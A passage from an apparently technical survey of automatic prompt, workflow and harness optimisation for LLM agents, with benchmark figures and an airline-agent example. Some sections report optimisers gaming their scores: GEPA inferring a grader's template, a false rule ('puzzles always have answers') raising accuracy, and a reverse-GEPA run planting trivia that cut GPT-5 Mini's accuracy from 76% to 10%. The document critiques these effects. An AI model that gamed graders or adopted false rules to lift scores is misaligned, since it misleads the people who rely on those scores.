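Lesort and colleagues tested six optimisers on eight models with 1,118 chess puzzles, half for optimising and half for testing. Each model read a description of the board and a list of legal moves, and the starting prompt told it to find the single best move. The 141 optimisation runs and the baseline tests cost about 800 dollars in total. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with the starting prompt and with three of the optimisers. BootstrapFewShot only adds worked examples. SIMBA compares good and bad attempts at the same task and turns the difference into new rules or examples.

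| Model | Starting prompt | BootstrapFewShot | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9 | 28.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 23.2 | 31.5 | no change |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 32.4 | 27.0 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 9.3 | not applicable |
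| GPT-4o mini | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Four models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Of the 47 combinations of model and optimiser, 14 passed the significance test, and chance alone would produce about two. None of the six optimisers raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average score, and two of them found nothing better than the starting prompt. Adding examples lowered Luna's score by 8.5 points but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's by 6. Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per position and Flash Lite wrote 14, which fits the earlier evidence that models trained to reason need examples less.

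The gains were also narrow. When three of the improved models played short games against the chess program Stockfish, the optimised prompts did not significantly improve their moves. Optimising a prompt against a score that covers only part of the real job may improve only that part.

Other audits also found that optimisation often fails. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 49% of 72 optimisation runs on Claude Haiku scored below the unoptimised prompt, yet on one task all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) suggests that the outcome depends on what limits the model. Optimisation can fix a misunderstanding about format or instructions, but it cannot supply missing knowledge or stop a length limit from cutting off the answer.

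Yang and Li tested this mainly on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model. With replies limited to 150 tokens, every optimisation method they tried stayed at the lowest score. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA tried 28 rewrites and accepted none. On a set of very hard exam questions, GEPA wrote sensible notes on chemistry and physics conventions, but the test score didn't improve. On financial analysis, contract extraction and mathematics tasks, their own optimisers matched the starting prompt or scored below it.

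On another model, gpt-6, GEPA raised the score on a financial-analysis task from 0.70 to 0.89. Yang and Li report the gain as 0.14, although the two scores differ by 0.19. They attribute about a quarter of the gain to GEPA inferring the grader's marking rules from the feedback, including a required template for the summary. Following those rules may not make the summary more useful to its reader. Their test sets for such tasks had only 20 examples, so they could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

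One of their own methods shows the danger of deploying whatever the optimiser returns. It began its search from a prompt altered by preset rules about the model. In 4 of 8 runs on two of the tasks, its final prompt scored between 0.13 and 0.17, while the unoptimised prompts scored 0.67 and 0.98. Keeping the original prompt as a candidate until the end prevents this. GEPA does so automatically because the starting candidate stays in the pool.

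### Which edits help, and a false one that did

No single piece of advice suits every task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, compared 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from optimisation runs to find which kinds of edit were associated with gains or losses. Four associations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding reminders such as "make sure to" was associated with a loss of 10.3 points on arithmetic problems, and demanding brevity with a loss of 8.3 on logic problems. On puzzles that require a sequence of steps, telling the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of 6.2 points, and adding irrelevant or redundant text with a loss of 6.0.

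These associations do not prove cause. Optimisers tend to add reminders after a prompt has failed, so the failures may explain the reminders. The arithmetic result comes mostly from one of two datasets, and the models already solved 97% of the arithmetic problems before optimisation, which left almost no room to improve. Still, a reminder may have a downside, and a builder can test each one by deleting it.

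Some instructions seem to help across many tasks. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) searched for one set of general instructions to put before the task description in all 42 of its benchmarks. These instructions worked almost as well as ProTeGi's prompts, which are tailored to each benchmark, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. Instructions on how to approach a problem, such as breaking it down first, became common during the search. Roles such as "you are an AI assistant" survived less often than chance would predict, although many default prompts begin with one. The search used models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the benefit almost disappeared on larger models.

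An edit can also raise the score by telling the model something false. Melcer and colleagues studied a very successful prompt for Web of Lies, a logic puzzle in which characters accuse each other of lying and the model must say who tells the truth. They tested the prompt with each of its eight parts removed and with each part alone. The part that mattered told the model that these puzzles are *always* designed to have definitive answers. In fact, the right answer is sometimes "unknown", but the model gave up and chose it much too often, so ruling it out helped more than it hurt.

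The false rule began with a mistake by a second model, which graded the answers. It marked a set of "unknown" answers wrong and labelled all three characters truthful, although the truthfulness of one could not be determined. The written criticism turned this mistake into a general claim about the puzzles, and the next prompt made it a command. When the feedback contained the correct answers instead, the optimiser wrote a milder, more accurate rule to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". The model often followed this rule only partly, and scored lower.

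The airline could get the same kind of prompt. If few of its past requests needed a member of staff and the agent transferred too many, an optimiser might write that the agent can settle every request itself. The score would rise, but customers who needed a member of staff would be unable to reach one. A person should therefore check each factual claim in the winning prompt against the policy.

### Optimised prompts can be brittle too

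An ordinary optimiser tests one exact wording of each prompt and keeps the highest scorer, without checking whether it still works when reworded. It may therefore keep a phrasing that happens to suit the model while slight variations of it do badly. Agrawal and colleagues showed how much small additions can matter by running GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, to an instruction about the answer's format. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder text from the format instruction instead of a number.

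Stability under rewording matters because people edit prompts after they have been optimised. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues describe medical software in which vendors, hospitals and local teams all edit the same instructions. On one task, they found that prompts with the same meaning and similar accuracy differed widely in how often a rewording changed the answer, so high accuracy does not guarantee stability.

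One remedy is to judge each prompt by its worst paraphrase. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, define the loss of a prompt $p$ as

$$L_S(p) = \max_{p' \in B(p)} L(p'),$$

where $L(p')$ is the error rate of prompt $p'$ and $B(p)$ is the set of prompts that mean the same as $p$. Their optimiser, TARE, looks for the prompt with the lowest $L_S$. In each round, a model writes several paraphrases of the current prompt, and the program tests them on a batch of tasks to find the worst. A second model reads the prompt, its worst paraphrase and the failures, and proposes improvements. The program then paraphrases each proposal as well, and keeps the one whose worst paraphrase does best. For a counting task, "Count the items below" might score well but fail when reworded, whereas "List the items one by one and count them" tends to work in any phrasing, because it describes a procedure.

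Across four reasoning tasks and five models, TARE usually beat TextGrad. With GPT-4o writing the prompts, GPT-3.5's accuracy on counting objects rose from 88.0% to 90.2%. A variant that paraphrases the output rules cautiously and the style freely did even better on many tasks, with gains of up to 14 points. These accuracies are for the final prompt as written, so they are more direct evidence for stable prompts' better generalisation than for their robustness to rewording. The models are also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

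The worst-paraphrase score is biased downwards, for the same reason that selection bias inflates the score of the best prompt. If three paraphrases are equally good and each is tested on 50 tasks, the lowest of the three scores will on average be about 6 points below their true level by chance. This does no harm when every candidate has the same number of paraphrases, but the gap between a prompt and its worst paraphrase can't be attributed entirely to brittleness.

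Kolbeinsson and colleagues use an average instead of a worst case. Their score for a prompt $P$ is

$$J(P) = \lambda_{\text{perf}}\, F(P) + \lambda_{\text{stab}}\, S(P),$$

where $F$ is accuracy, $S$ is minus the flip rate, and the two weights $\lambda$ set their relative importance. The flip rate is the share of answers that change when a paraphrase replaces the prompt. The team compared equal weights with a search for accuracy alone, using three models on three tasks of reading medical records. Equal weights lowered the flip rate in eight of nine cases, by 7 points on average over all nine. Accuracy fell in seven cases, by an average of 4 points over all nine.

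The largest improvement, which is also the most doubtful, was on the yes-or-no question of whether a patient's chart supports an instruction. Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate fell from 31% to 4%, but its accuracy also fell, from 63% to 53%. A prompt that made the model say "yes" to almost everything would produce similar numbers, because the model would rarely change its answer. It is safer to treat stability as a condition, like the rules in the previous section, and accept a new prompt only if its flip rate is below a limit and it is at least as accurate as the old one. The experiment used 50 examples and three runs per setting, which is too few to settle how large the trade-off between stability and accuracy usually is.

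Testing three paraphrases of each candidate prompt as well as the original would require the airline to run four times as many rollouts. It could run fewer by optimising for accuracy alone, then testing paraphrases of only the best three or four candidates and choosing among them.

### When the search is worth its cost

For the airline, a search of 1,000 rollouts costs 100 dollars, and running the old and new prompts on the 100 held-out requests costs another 20. If each failed request takes 4 dollars of staff time to resolve (another invented figure), an improvement of 5 points would save 20 dollars per 100 requests, so the search and test would pay for themselves after 600 requests. A longer prompt also adds to running costs because the model processes it again at every step. In Chen's comparison, GEPA's prompts were 650 to 1,850 tokens longer than those from DCPS, which adds 4,000 to 11,000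 input tokens over a six-step conversation.

Optimising the wording fixes only some kinds of failure, so the builder should sort about 30 failed traces by cause before paying for a search. It is likely to help when the agent breaks unstated rules, produces rejected formats or neglects a step. If the agent lacks a fact, it needs a tool to look it up. If its replies are cut off, it needs a higher length limit, and if the reasoning is too hard for it, it needs a stronger model. When one sentence would fix most of the failures, as with the airline's dates, writing it by hand is cheaper than running an optimiser.

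When there are many such failures, a sensible first attempt is to generate about 20 prompts from solved examples and keep the best, which recovered most of GEPA's gains in Chen's tests. GEPA is worth its extra rollouts if that attempt stalls and the traces show early errors that spoil later steps. If the agent uses a strong reasoning model and its prompt already states the rules and the format, either method will most likely return the original prompt.

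## Choosing and improving the planning procedure automatically

The optimisers described so far edit a prompt's wording but don't change the order of the agent's steps. The airline's agent looks up the booking, searches for flights, makes an offer and changes the flight because its builder wrote the instructions in that order. The builder also chose a step-by-step pattern like ReAct before seeing any scores. Programs can search over these choices too, by rewriting the planning instructions, picking among known planning patterns, or writing the control code that connects the model calls.

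### Why a plan is harder to improve than a single answer

A rollout usually succeeds only if all its important steps succeed. If each of the airline agent's six steps works with probability 0.92, independently of the others, the whole conversation succeeds with probability $0.92^6 \approx 0.61$. A better instruction that raises one step to 0.99 lifts the total only to $0.92^5 \times 0.99 \approx 0.65$. This gain of under 5 points is smaller than the 7-point standard error of a test on 50 requests, so an optimiser that uses only final scores would often discard the better instruction.

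The score also comes at the end and does not show which step failed. If the agent misreads the fare in step 1, no one may notice the error until the customer complains in step 5. Some jobs have no final score. For example, a person who plans a holiday with a chatbot may leave without saying whether the plan was any good.

Strict output formats also make prompts harder to optimise, because control code has to parse each of the agent's replies. If an optimiser changes one word of the format instructions, every rollout can fail, even if the new plan is good.

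### Rewriting the planning steps from traces

*REPROMPT* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) presents an optimiser that works without a final score, using feedback that appears while the agent works, such as error messages or the agent's own written thoughts.

1. Run the agent on a small batch of tasks and save the traces.
2. Have a second model read the whole batch and write down the main recurring problem, or a thought that repeatedly helped, without details of any single task.
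3. Have a third model propose several remedies and choose one. It must prefer remedies that suit every task, and remedies that first check whether the problem is present. For a travel budget, that means estimating the cost of a typical trip before looking for savings.
4. Have the same model insert the remedy into the planning instructions, as a new step or as a more concrete version of an old one.
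5. Repeat until the prompt stops changing.

RePrompt can change only the planning steps, so the task description, format rules and examples stay the same. If the original prompt has no steps, it first adds two that tell the model to analyse the problem and then solve it.

The clearest gain came from a task in which GPT-4 translates descriptions of actions into PDDL, a formal language that lists each action's preconditions and effects. The optimiser used experts' corrections from one domain, changing car tyres. In a different domain, household chores, the new prompt cut errors from 52 to 23 and wrongly translated actions from 19 to 12, out of 22.

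The planning results are weaker. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day itineraries with budgets and other constraints, the share of fully correct plans rose from 2.78% to 3.89%, or from five to seven out of 180. The 180 tasks included the ten used for optimisation, which accounted for one of the two extra successes, so the gain on unseen tasks was one plan in 170. The agent delivered a plan far more often (99% of the time, up from 77%), but the share of plans that met all the hard constraints, such as the budget, fell from 34% to 26%. It also kept inventing flight numbers, because the feedback rarely mentioned them. On a meeting-scheduling task, DeepSeek-R1 went from 21% to 26% on 100 problems, a gain of less than one standard error.

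RePrompt also shows that an optimiser can easily break a required format. Its optimiser sometimes changed "Preconditions" to lower case, although its instructions forbade this, and the program that extracted the answers could no longer find them. At other times it returned a template with a placeholder where the examples belonged. The researchers fixed these faults with a syntax check and a further model call. A builder can prevent most of them by giving the optimiser only the planning steps and using ordinary code to join the result to the fixed parts of the prompt.

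### Error rules and a filter for weak prompts

In RePrompt, a model works out what went wrong from the traces. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2024), in *PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)*, gave that job to people, reasoning that people are poor at writing prompts but good at recognising errors. Before the search, a person writes rules that detect typical failures and produce a message about each one. Some rules apply to any agent, such as those that detect a badly formatted reply or a repeated action. Others apply to one task, such as a rule that detects a robot leaving its grid. Each new task needs only two to four new rules. For the airline, one might detect that the agent changed a booking before the customer agreed.

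PROMST runs each prompt on several tasks and stops a rollout at its first error. To credit partial progress, it scores prompts by the share of sub-goals reached, so a robot that delivers three of four boxes gets 0.75 instead of 0. A model then summarises ten randomly chosen error messages, and another writes new prompts from the summary. The first round produces 20 prompts, and each later round produces eight from each of the five best.

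Testing that many prompts is expensive, so from the fourth round PROMST predicts which ones are worth testing. It trains five copies of a small language model to predict a prompt's score from its text, using the prompts already tested. It tests a new prompt only if

$$\bar m + v + e \;\ge\; 0.8\, s_{\max},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the five predictions, $v$ their variance, $e$ the average error of the five models on prompts they did not train on, and $s_{\max}$ the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 0.60, so the threshold is 0.48. A prompt with $\bar m = 0.40$ and $v = 0.002$ fails if $e = 0.05$, because the sum is 0.452. If the predictor is less accurate and $e = 0.10$, the sum is 0.502 and PROMST tests the prompt. The filter is therefore lenient while the predictor is poor. Almost all of that leniency comes from $e$, because predictions that differ by a standard deviation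 of 0.05 add only 0.0025 through $v$.

Across ten multi-step tasks with GPT-4, the starting prompts averaged 0.51, the best rival optimiser 0.61 and PROMST 0.69. With GPT-3.5 on eleven tasks, the averages were 0.13, 0.27 and 0.32. PROMST had the highest score on eight tasks with each model.

The team also tested which parts of the error messages matter. On BoxLift, a task in which robots lift boxes together, rephrasing the messages barely changed the result (0.93 instead of 0.90), but leaving out the agent's faulty reply lowered it to 0.73. A builder can therefore write the rules quickly, as long as each message quotes the faulty reply.

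The filter is harder to recommend for a small project because its predictor needs around 100 tested prompts to train on. At 50 requests per prompt, the airline would spend 500 dollars before the filter discarded anything.

### Choosing among planning patterns

RePrompt and PROMST improve a plan within a pattern that someone has already chosen. Spiess, Vaziri and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPDL*, made the pattern itself part of the search. AutoPDL chooses among four:

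- In a *direct answer*, the model receives the question and replies.
- With a *chain of thought*, the model sees solved examples with their reasoning and writes its own reasoning before the answer.
- In *ReWOO*, one model call writes a thought and all the actions, code carries out the actions, and a last call writes the answer from the results. This is open-loop planning.
- *ReAct* is the closed-loop counterpart of ReWOO.

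The search also picks how many worked examples to include (none, three or five), which examples to use and, for ReAct, which of three system prompts to use. It produces a short program that a person can read and edit.

#### Successive halving

There are far too many combinations to test them all thoroughly, so AutoPDL uses *successive halving*. It tests many configurations on a few tasks, drops the worse half, doubles the number of tasks, and repeats until one configuration is left. With 16 configurations and 10 tasks in the first round, the search looks like this:

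| Round | Configurations | Tasks for each | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 160 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Total | | | 640 |

Testing all 16 on 80 tasks would take 1,280 rollouts. In general, $n$ configurations need $\log_2 n$ rounds. If the first round uses $v$ tasks, every round takes $nv$ rollouts, for a total of $nv\log_2 n$. The last round uses $vn/2$ tasks, and testing all $n$ configurations on that many would take $n^2v/2$ rollouts. The ratio of the first total to the second is $2\log_2 n / n$, which falls from one half for 16 configurations to less than a fifth for 64.

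The saving comes with a risk, because the first cut is based on very little evidence. Suppose one configuration has a true success rate of 70% and the other 15 have 60%. If all the scores are independent, the best configuration ranks in the worse half after 10 tasks about one time in four. Starting with 20 tasks would lower that risk but double the compute. Spiess and colleagues started their own runs with 100 configurations on 16 tasks.

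#### Gains and winners

They tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of task. They report a mean gain of 9.06 points over the direct answer, with a standard deviation of 15.3. (The 21 gains in their main table average 9.6.) The median gain was 6.9 points, and seven of the 21 combinations of model and task did not improve at all.

The largest gain, 68.9 points, seems to come from fixing the output format. FEVER asks whether a claim is true or false, so guessing should get about half the answers right, but Granite 13B scored 6.5% with direct answers. The scoring program counts a reply as wrong unless its last line contains exactly one of the words "true" and "false". Most of the model's replies must have broken this rule, and the worked examples probably taught it the format. Without this case, the average gain is 6.7 points.

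The winning pattern varied with both the task and the model. The table shows for how many of the seven models each pattern won.

| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | ReWOO | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 4 | 0 | not tested | 3 |

ReAct won only in programming, where the agent can run its code and respond to errors. This fits the idea that step-by-step planning helps when each result is hard to foresee. But ReAct's examples may also have hurt its performance. The team generated them from templates, and the order of the searches in the FEVER examples was arbitrary. MBPP+ had only 39 selection tasks, so each score had a standard error of about 8 points, and chance could have decided which pattern won when scores were close.

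### Letting a model design the agent

AutoPDL can choose only from patterns that people have already invented. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) let a model write new ones. Each design is a program that takes a question, calls a language model any number of times and returns an answer. Because code can express any sequence of calls, branches and loops, the search is not limited to a fixed set of patterns.

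The method keeps an archive of designs with their scores, starting with known ones such as chain of thought. In each round, GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new idea, implements it, and revises it twice. The program then tests the design on selection tasks, and if the code crashes, GPT-4 gets up to five attempts to repair it. The design joins the archive even if it scores badly, because it may contain an idea that a later design can use. After 25 to 30 rounds, the method selects the best design.

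The designs ran on GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date. On reading comprehension, the best automatically found design scored 79.4, against 65.8 for the best hand-written one. On multilingual mathematics, the scores were 53.4% and 39.0%. The gains on science and general knowledge were about 3 to 4 points, within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for those questions, which rearranging the model calls cannot supply. A typical successful design generated several answers, criticised them from different points of view, and combined the best. All the tasks were single questions, so the experiments did not test agents that act over many steps.

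### Searching workflows by tree search

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argued in *AFlow* that a flat archive makes poor use of experience, and organised the search as a tree using *Monte Carlo tree search*. This method became known through programs that play board games, where it grows a tree of possible moves. It spends most of its trials on branches that have done well, keeps trying some of the others, and passes each result back up the tree to guide later choices. In AFlow, each point in the tree is a complete workflow and each branch is one edit to it. The search starts from a single model call with an empty prompt and repeats four steps.

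1. *Selection.* Draw one of the best workflows so far, or the original one, with better workflows more likely.
2. *Expansion.* Show a model that workflow, its failures, and the earlier edits to it with their effects. The model makes one change, such as adding a review step or rewriting a prompt.
3. *Evaluation.* Run the new workflow five times on the selection tasks and average the scores.
4. *Backpropagation.* Record with the parent workflow whether the edit helped, so that the model does not repeat a failed one.

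The probability of drawing workflow $i$ out of $n$ in step 1 is

$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}},$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The first term gives every workflow an equal chance and the second favours high scores. For three workflows that score 60, 58 and 50 percent, the probabilities are 0.61, 0.31 and 0.08. Anyone who copies the formula should check the units. If the scores are written as 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, each workflow gets a probability of about a third, and the search hardly favours the better ones.

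AFlow also saves money by testing workflows on only some of the candidate tasks. It runs the empty workflow five times on every candidate and keeps the tasks whose scores vary most, because tasks that always succeed or always fail provide little information. However, an edit can break a task that always used to succeed without the search detecting it.

After 20 rounds, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 with GPT-4o mini across six question-answering, mathematics and programming benchmarks. Direct answers averaged 72.8, and the best manual method, which generates five answers and combines them, averaged 76.0. AFlow's advertised improvements of 5.7% over manual methods and 19.5% over ADAS are relative gains, equal to 4.3 and 13.1 points. ADAS averaged only 67.2 in this comparison, which is lower than direct answers and contrasts sharply with the results in its own paper.

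Like ADAS, AFlow searched for ways to answer single questions. *FlowScout* (2026) extends workflow search to agents that call tools, using records of earlier attempts as a guide. Other systems rewrite the agent's entire harness.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Later work has tested whether the elaborate parts of these searches are worth including. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) compared three ways of using the archive in an ADAS-style search: showing the model every earlier design, only the seven starting designs, or the seven best so far. On held-out questions from four benchmarks, the winning designs averaged 52.2, 55.9 and 55.2 respectively, compared with 49.0 for the best starting design. Showing every earlier design was therefore worse than showing only the starting ones, probably because weak designs crowded the prompt. With three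 runs per setting, the difference between the other two methods means little.

El and colleagues also calculated when a search pays for itself. Suppose it costs $C_0$ once, and the new design costs $c_1$ per request and succeeds with probability $p_1$, while the old one costs $c_0$ and succeeds with probability $p_0$. The new design has a lower cost per success after $n$ requests if

$$\frac{C_0 + n c_1}{n p_1} < \frac{c_0}{p_0}, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac{C_0}{c_0\,p_1/p_0 - c_1}.$$

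In their experiments, this took about 15,000 questions on two of the benchmarks and never happened on the other two. Either result is possible for the airline. If a search costs 100 dollars and raises success from 60% to 70%, but also raises the cost of a rollout from 10 to 11 cents, it breaks even after 15,000 requests. If the cost of a rollout rises to 12 cents instead, the search never breaks even.

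But this calculation leaves out any cost of a failure beyond the attempt itself. That is reasonable when a checker can reject a wrong answer and the agent can try again. If each failed request costs 4 dollars of staff time, as at the airline, the same search saves 39 cents per request and recovers its cost after about 260 requests.

Many automatically designed workflows assign roles such as solver and reviewer to separate calls of the same model. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Amazon and elsewhere ran AFlow's workflows in one continuous conversation, in which a single model played each role in turn. Their averages over the six benchmarks, again with GPT-4o mini, were:

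| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.9 | not reported |
| AFlow, separate calls | 78.9 | 6.28 dollars |
| AFlow, one conversation | 77.7 | 4.09 dollars |

AFlow beat a direct answer by 6.0 points here, compared with 7.5 in its own paper. Using one conversation kept 4.8 of those points at about two thirds of the price. The saving comes from the *cache*, stored calculations that let a provider avoid processing the same text again. The team estimated the saving by assuming perfect caching. When they measured running time with a small open model on a programming benchmark, using one conversation was only 3% faster.

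Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied more recent models in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*. They ran about 1,700 AFlow searches on 26 kinds of logic puzzle, with GPT-5.4 proposing edits and its smaller versions running the workflows, and kept all 28,568 workflows instead of only the winners. They looked for features associated with high scores in searches set aside for testing. Workflows that began with several independent solvers and then merged their answers scored 0.045 lower than others. Agents that took turns adding to one shared document scored 0.135 higher than agents that debated. More specific prompts, with named slots for passing earlier results along, were associated with a gain of 0.118.

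These are correlations within searches, and a search tends to add detail to prompts that already work, which would make detail look more useful than it is. They still suggest that a builder should improve the prompts of a simple workflow before adding agents. The puzzles also involved no tools, so the results may not carry over to an agent like the airline's.

### One procedure for all requests, or one for each

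AutoPDL, ADAS and AFlow each produce one procedure for a whole set of tasks. Other systems write a new workflow for every request. This could help an airline, since refunding a ticket and correcting a misspelled name take different steps, but each request then requires an extra model call to design the workflow.

*Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares AFlow's single best workflow with ScoreFlow, a trained model that writes a workflow for each request. Over four benchmarks, AFlow's workflow averaged 92.3 and ScoreFlow averaged 93.1. ScoreFlow scored higher on three of the four, by at most 1.5 points.

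They also argue that a few general workflows can replace individual ones, because on average at least one of AFlow's five best workflows solved each of 94.6% of the questions. That comparison is too generous because it counts a question as solved if any of the five gets it right, but an agent in use must pick one answer without knowing which is correct. The five workflows averaged no better than the best one alone.

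The best workflows also scored almost the same, so full testing in the later rounds added little. Wang and colleagues' method runs a few full tests, then asks the model that designs the workflows to predict the scores of later ones, and corrects the predictions with 1% to 3% of the selection tasks. It used up to 83% fewer tokens and lost 0.61% of performance on average. The predictions were off by 0.16 on average, far too much to rank workflows with similar scores, so the method probably works because the choice between them hardly matters.

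Workflow generators can also be sensitive to wording. In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reworded 1,255 task descriptions and scored the similarity of the resulting workflows from 0 to 1, based on their steps and the order of those steps. For paraphrased tasks, AFlow's workflows scored 0.49 and ScoreFlow's 0.73. But AFlow scored only 0.60 when the wording did not change, so much of its variation comes from the search itself. Different workflows may also work equally well, as AFlow's five best did. The variation mainly makes a generated procedure harder for a person to review, especially if each customer gets a new one.

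A middle course is to sort requests into a few kinds and choose a procedure for each, but this needs more data. If the airline divides its 50 selection requests among five kinds, each kind has 10, and a success rate near 60% has a standard error of 15 points, which is too large to tell most procedures apart. The airline is better off using one procedure for everything until it finds in its traces a kind of request that needs a different order of steps, such as a refund that staff must approve first. It can then collect more requests of that kind and run successive halving on them alone.

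## Letting a model rewrite the whole harness

Workflow searches such as AFlow rearrange an agent's model calls but leave its loop, tools, memory and stopping rules as the builder wrote them. In 2026 many researchers moved on to *harness evolution*, in which a model repeatedly rewrites all of this code, guided by scores and traces. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models do this, describes a shift from prompt tuning to workflow optimisation and then to rewriting executable harness code.

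A prompt optimiser can fix the airline's date error only by rewording the prompt, but a model that edits the harness can also convert the date in code. Some improvements need several changes at once. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checking step, which may require the harness to store more information and stop under a different rule. An optimiser that could edit only one of these parts might see no gain and discard a good idea.

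Rewriting a whole harness was hard because testing one can produce more evidence than any model can read at once. Lee and colleagues estimate that testing one harness in their experiments produced up to 10 million tokens of material for the next rewrite, compared with about 8,000 for testing one prompt in GEPA's experiments. A coding agent such as Claude Code can search the evidence files, open the few it needs, and write and run a program. Lee and colleagues think the approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved sharply.

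### Meta-Harness, step by step

Their system, Meta-Harness, has a very simple outer loop.

1. Run a few existing harnesses on a set of search tasks, and save the code, scores and traces of each in its own folder.
2. Start a coding agent with access to all the folders. It chooses which files to read and works out why earlier harnesses failed.
3. The coding agent writes one or more new harnesses.
4. A short test loads each new harness and runs it on a few examples, which catches most broken programs in seconds.
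5. A separate program scores the working harnesses on the search tasks and saves the results in new folders.
6. Repeat from step 2. At the end, keep every harness that no other beats on both accuracy and the amount of text it uses, and run these on held-out tasks.

GEPA uses a formula to choose which prompt to rewrite next. Meta-Harness leaves that choice to the coding agent, which may start from any earlier harness or combine several. The experiments used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 as the coding agent. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and took a few hours. On Terminal-Bench, the agent read a median of 82 files per round, divided about equally between earlier code and traces.

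Lee and colleagues tested which of these files matter, using tasks in which a model learns to classify legal cases, symptoms and chemical reactions from labelled examples. When the coding agent could read only code and scores, the median harness got 34.6% right. Adding summaries of the traces raised this only to 34.9%, while access to the full traces raised it to 50.0%. The harness they selected scored 48.6% on held-out tests, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much text.

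The advantage was smaller in mathematics, where the search produced a method for looking up similar solved problems. This raised accuracy on olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, but ordinary keyword search alone raised it by 3.4 points. The paper calls all five models held out, although the team had used one of them to select the harness.

Someone still has to write a prompt by hand to tell the coding agent what to do during the search. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions affected the results more than changing the number of rounds or candidates. They advise running a few short searches to debug the instructions, which should state the goal, the required output and what is forbidden, but leave the diagnosis to the agent. The builder therefore still refines a prompt by trial and error, but can use one prompt for a whole search.

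### One edit and what it did to the score

The Terminal-Bench search started from two hand-written harnesses, including a strong one called Terminus-KIRA, which scored 64.4% in the search. In each of the first two rounds, the coding agent fixed a plausible bug and added instructions to clean up files, and the scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. In round 3 it attributed the drops to the clean-up instructions, which both versions shared, and tested bug fixes without them, scoring 63.3%. Three more attempts to change the prompt, the waiting time or the way the agent finishes a task also scored below 64.4%.

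In round 7 the coding agent added about 80 lines without changing the existing code. Before the first model call, the new code runs one shell command and puts the output in the prompt. The output lists the contents of the working folder, the installed programming languages, the package managers and the available memory. Agents otherwise typically spend their first two to four steps gathering this information. If the command takes longer than 15 seconds, the harness continues without the output.

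This version was the best of the run. With Opus 4.6, the final harness solved 76.4% of Terminal-Bench, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, and it did better on 7 of the 89 tasks. Those tasks needed unusual software, such as biology libraries or chess engines, that the agent could not assume was installed. The airline could similarly have code look up a booking as soon as the customer gives the booking number, which would save the model a step.

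The size of the gain is uncertain. A difference of 1.7 points is about one and a half tasks, and Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks because they thought a split would leave too few for the search. They did check the code for text copied from particular tasks. The coding agent may also have based its reasoning about the clean-up instructions partly on chance differences in scores. All the scores reported from the search are multiples of 1/90, which suggests 90 rollouts per candidate. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 7 points, or somewhat less because the tasks repeat, so drops of 5.6 and 6.7 points could be noise.

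### Edits that come with predictions

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires the optimiser to predict the effects of every edit. The harness keeps seven kinds of component in separate files, including the system prompt, tool code, long-term memory and *middleware*, code that runs between the steps of the loop. In each round, the agent attempts all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks twice. One model condenses the traces into a report on each task, and another reads the reports and edits the files. For each edit, the second model records the failures that prompted the change, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects the edit to fix and the tasks the edit might break. The program compares these predictions with the next round's results and undoes edits that did not work.

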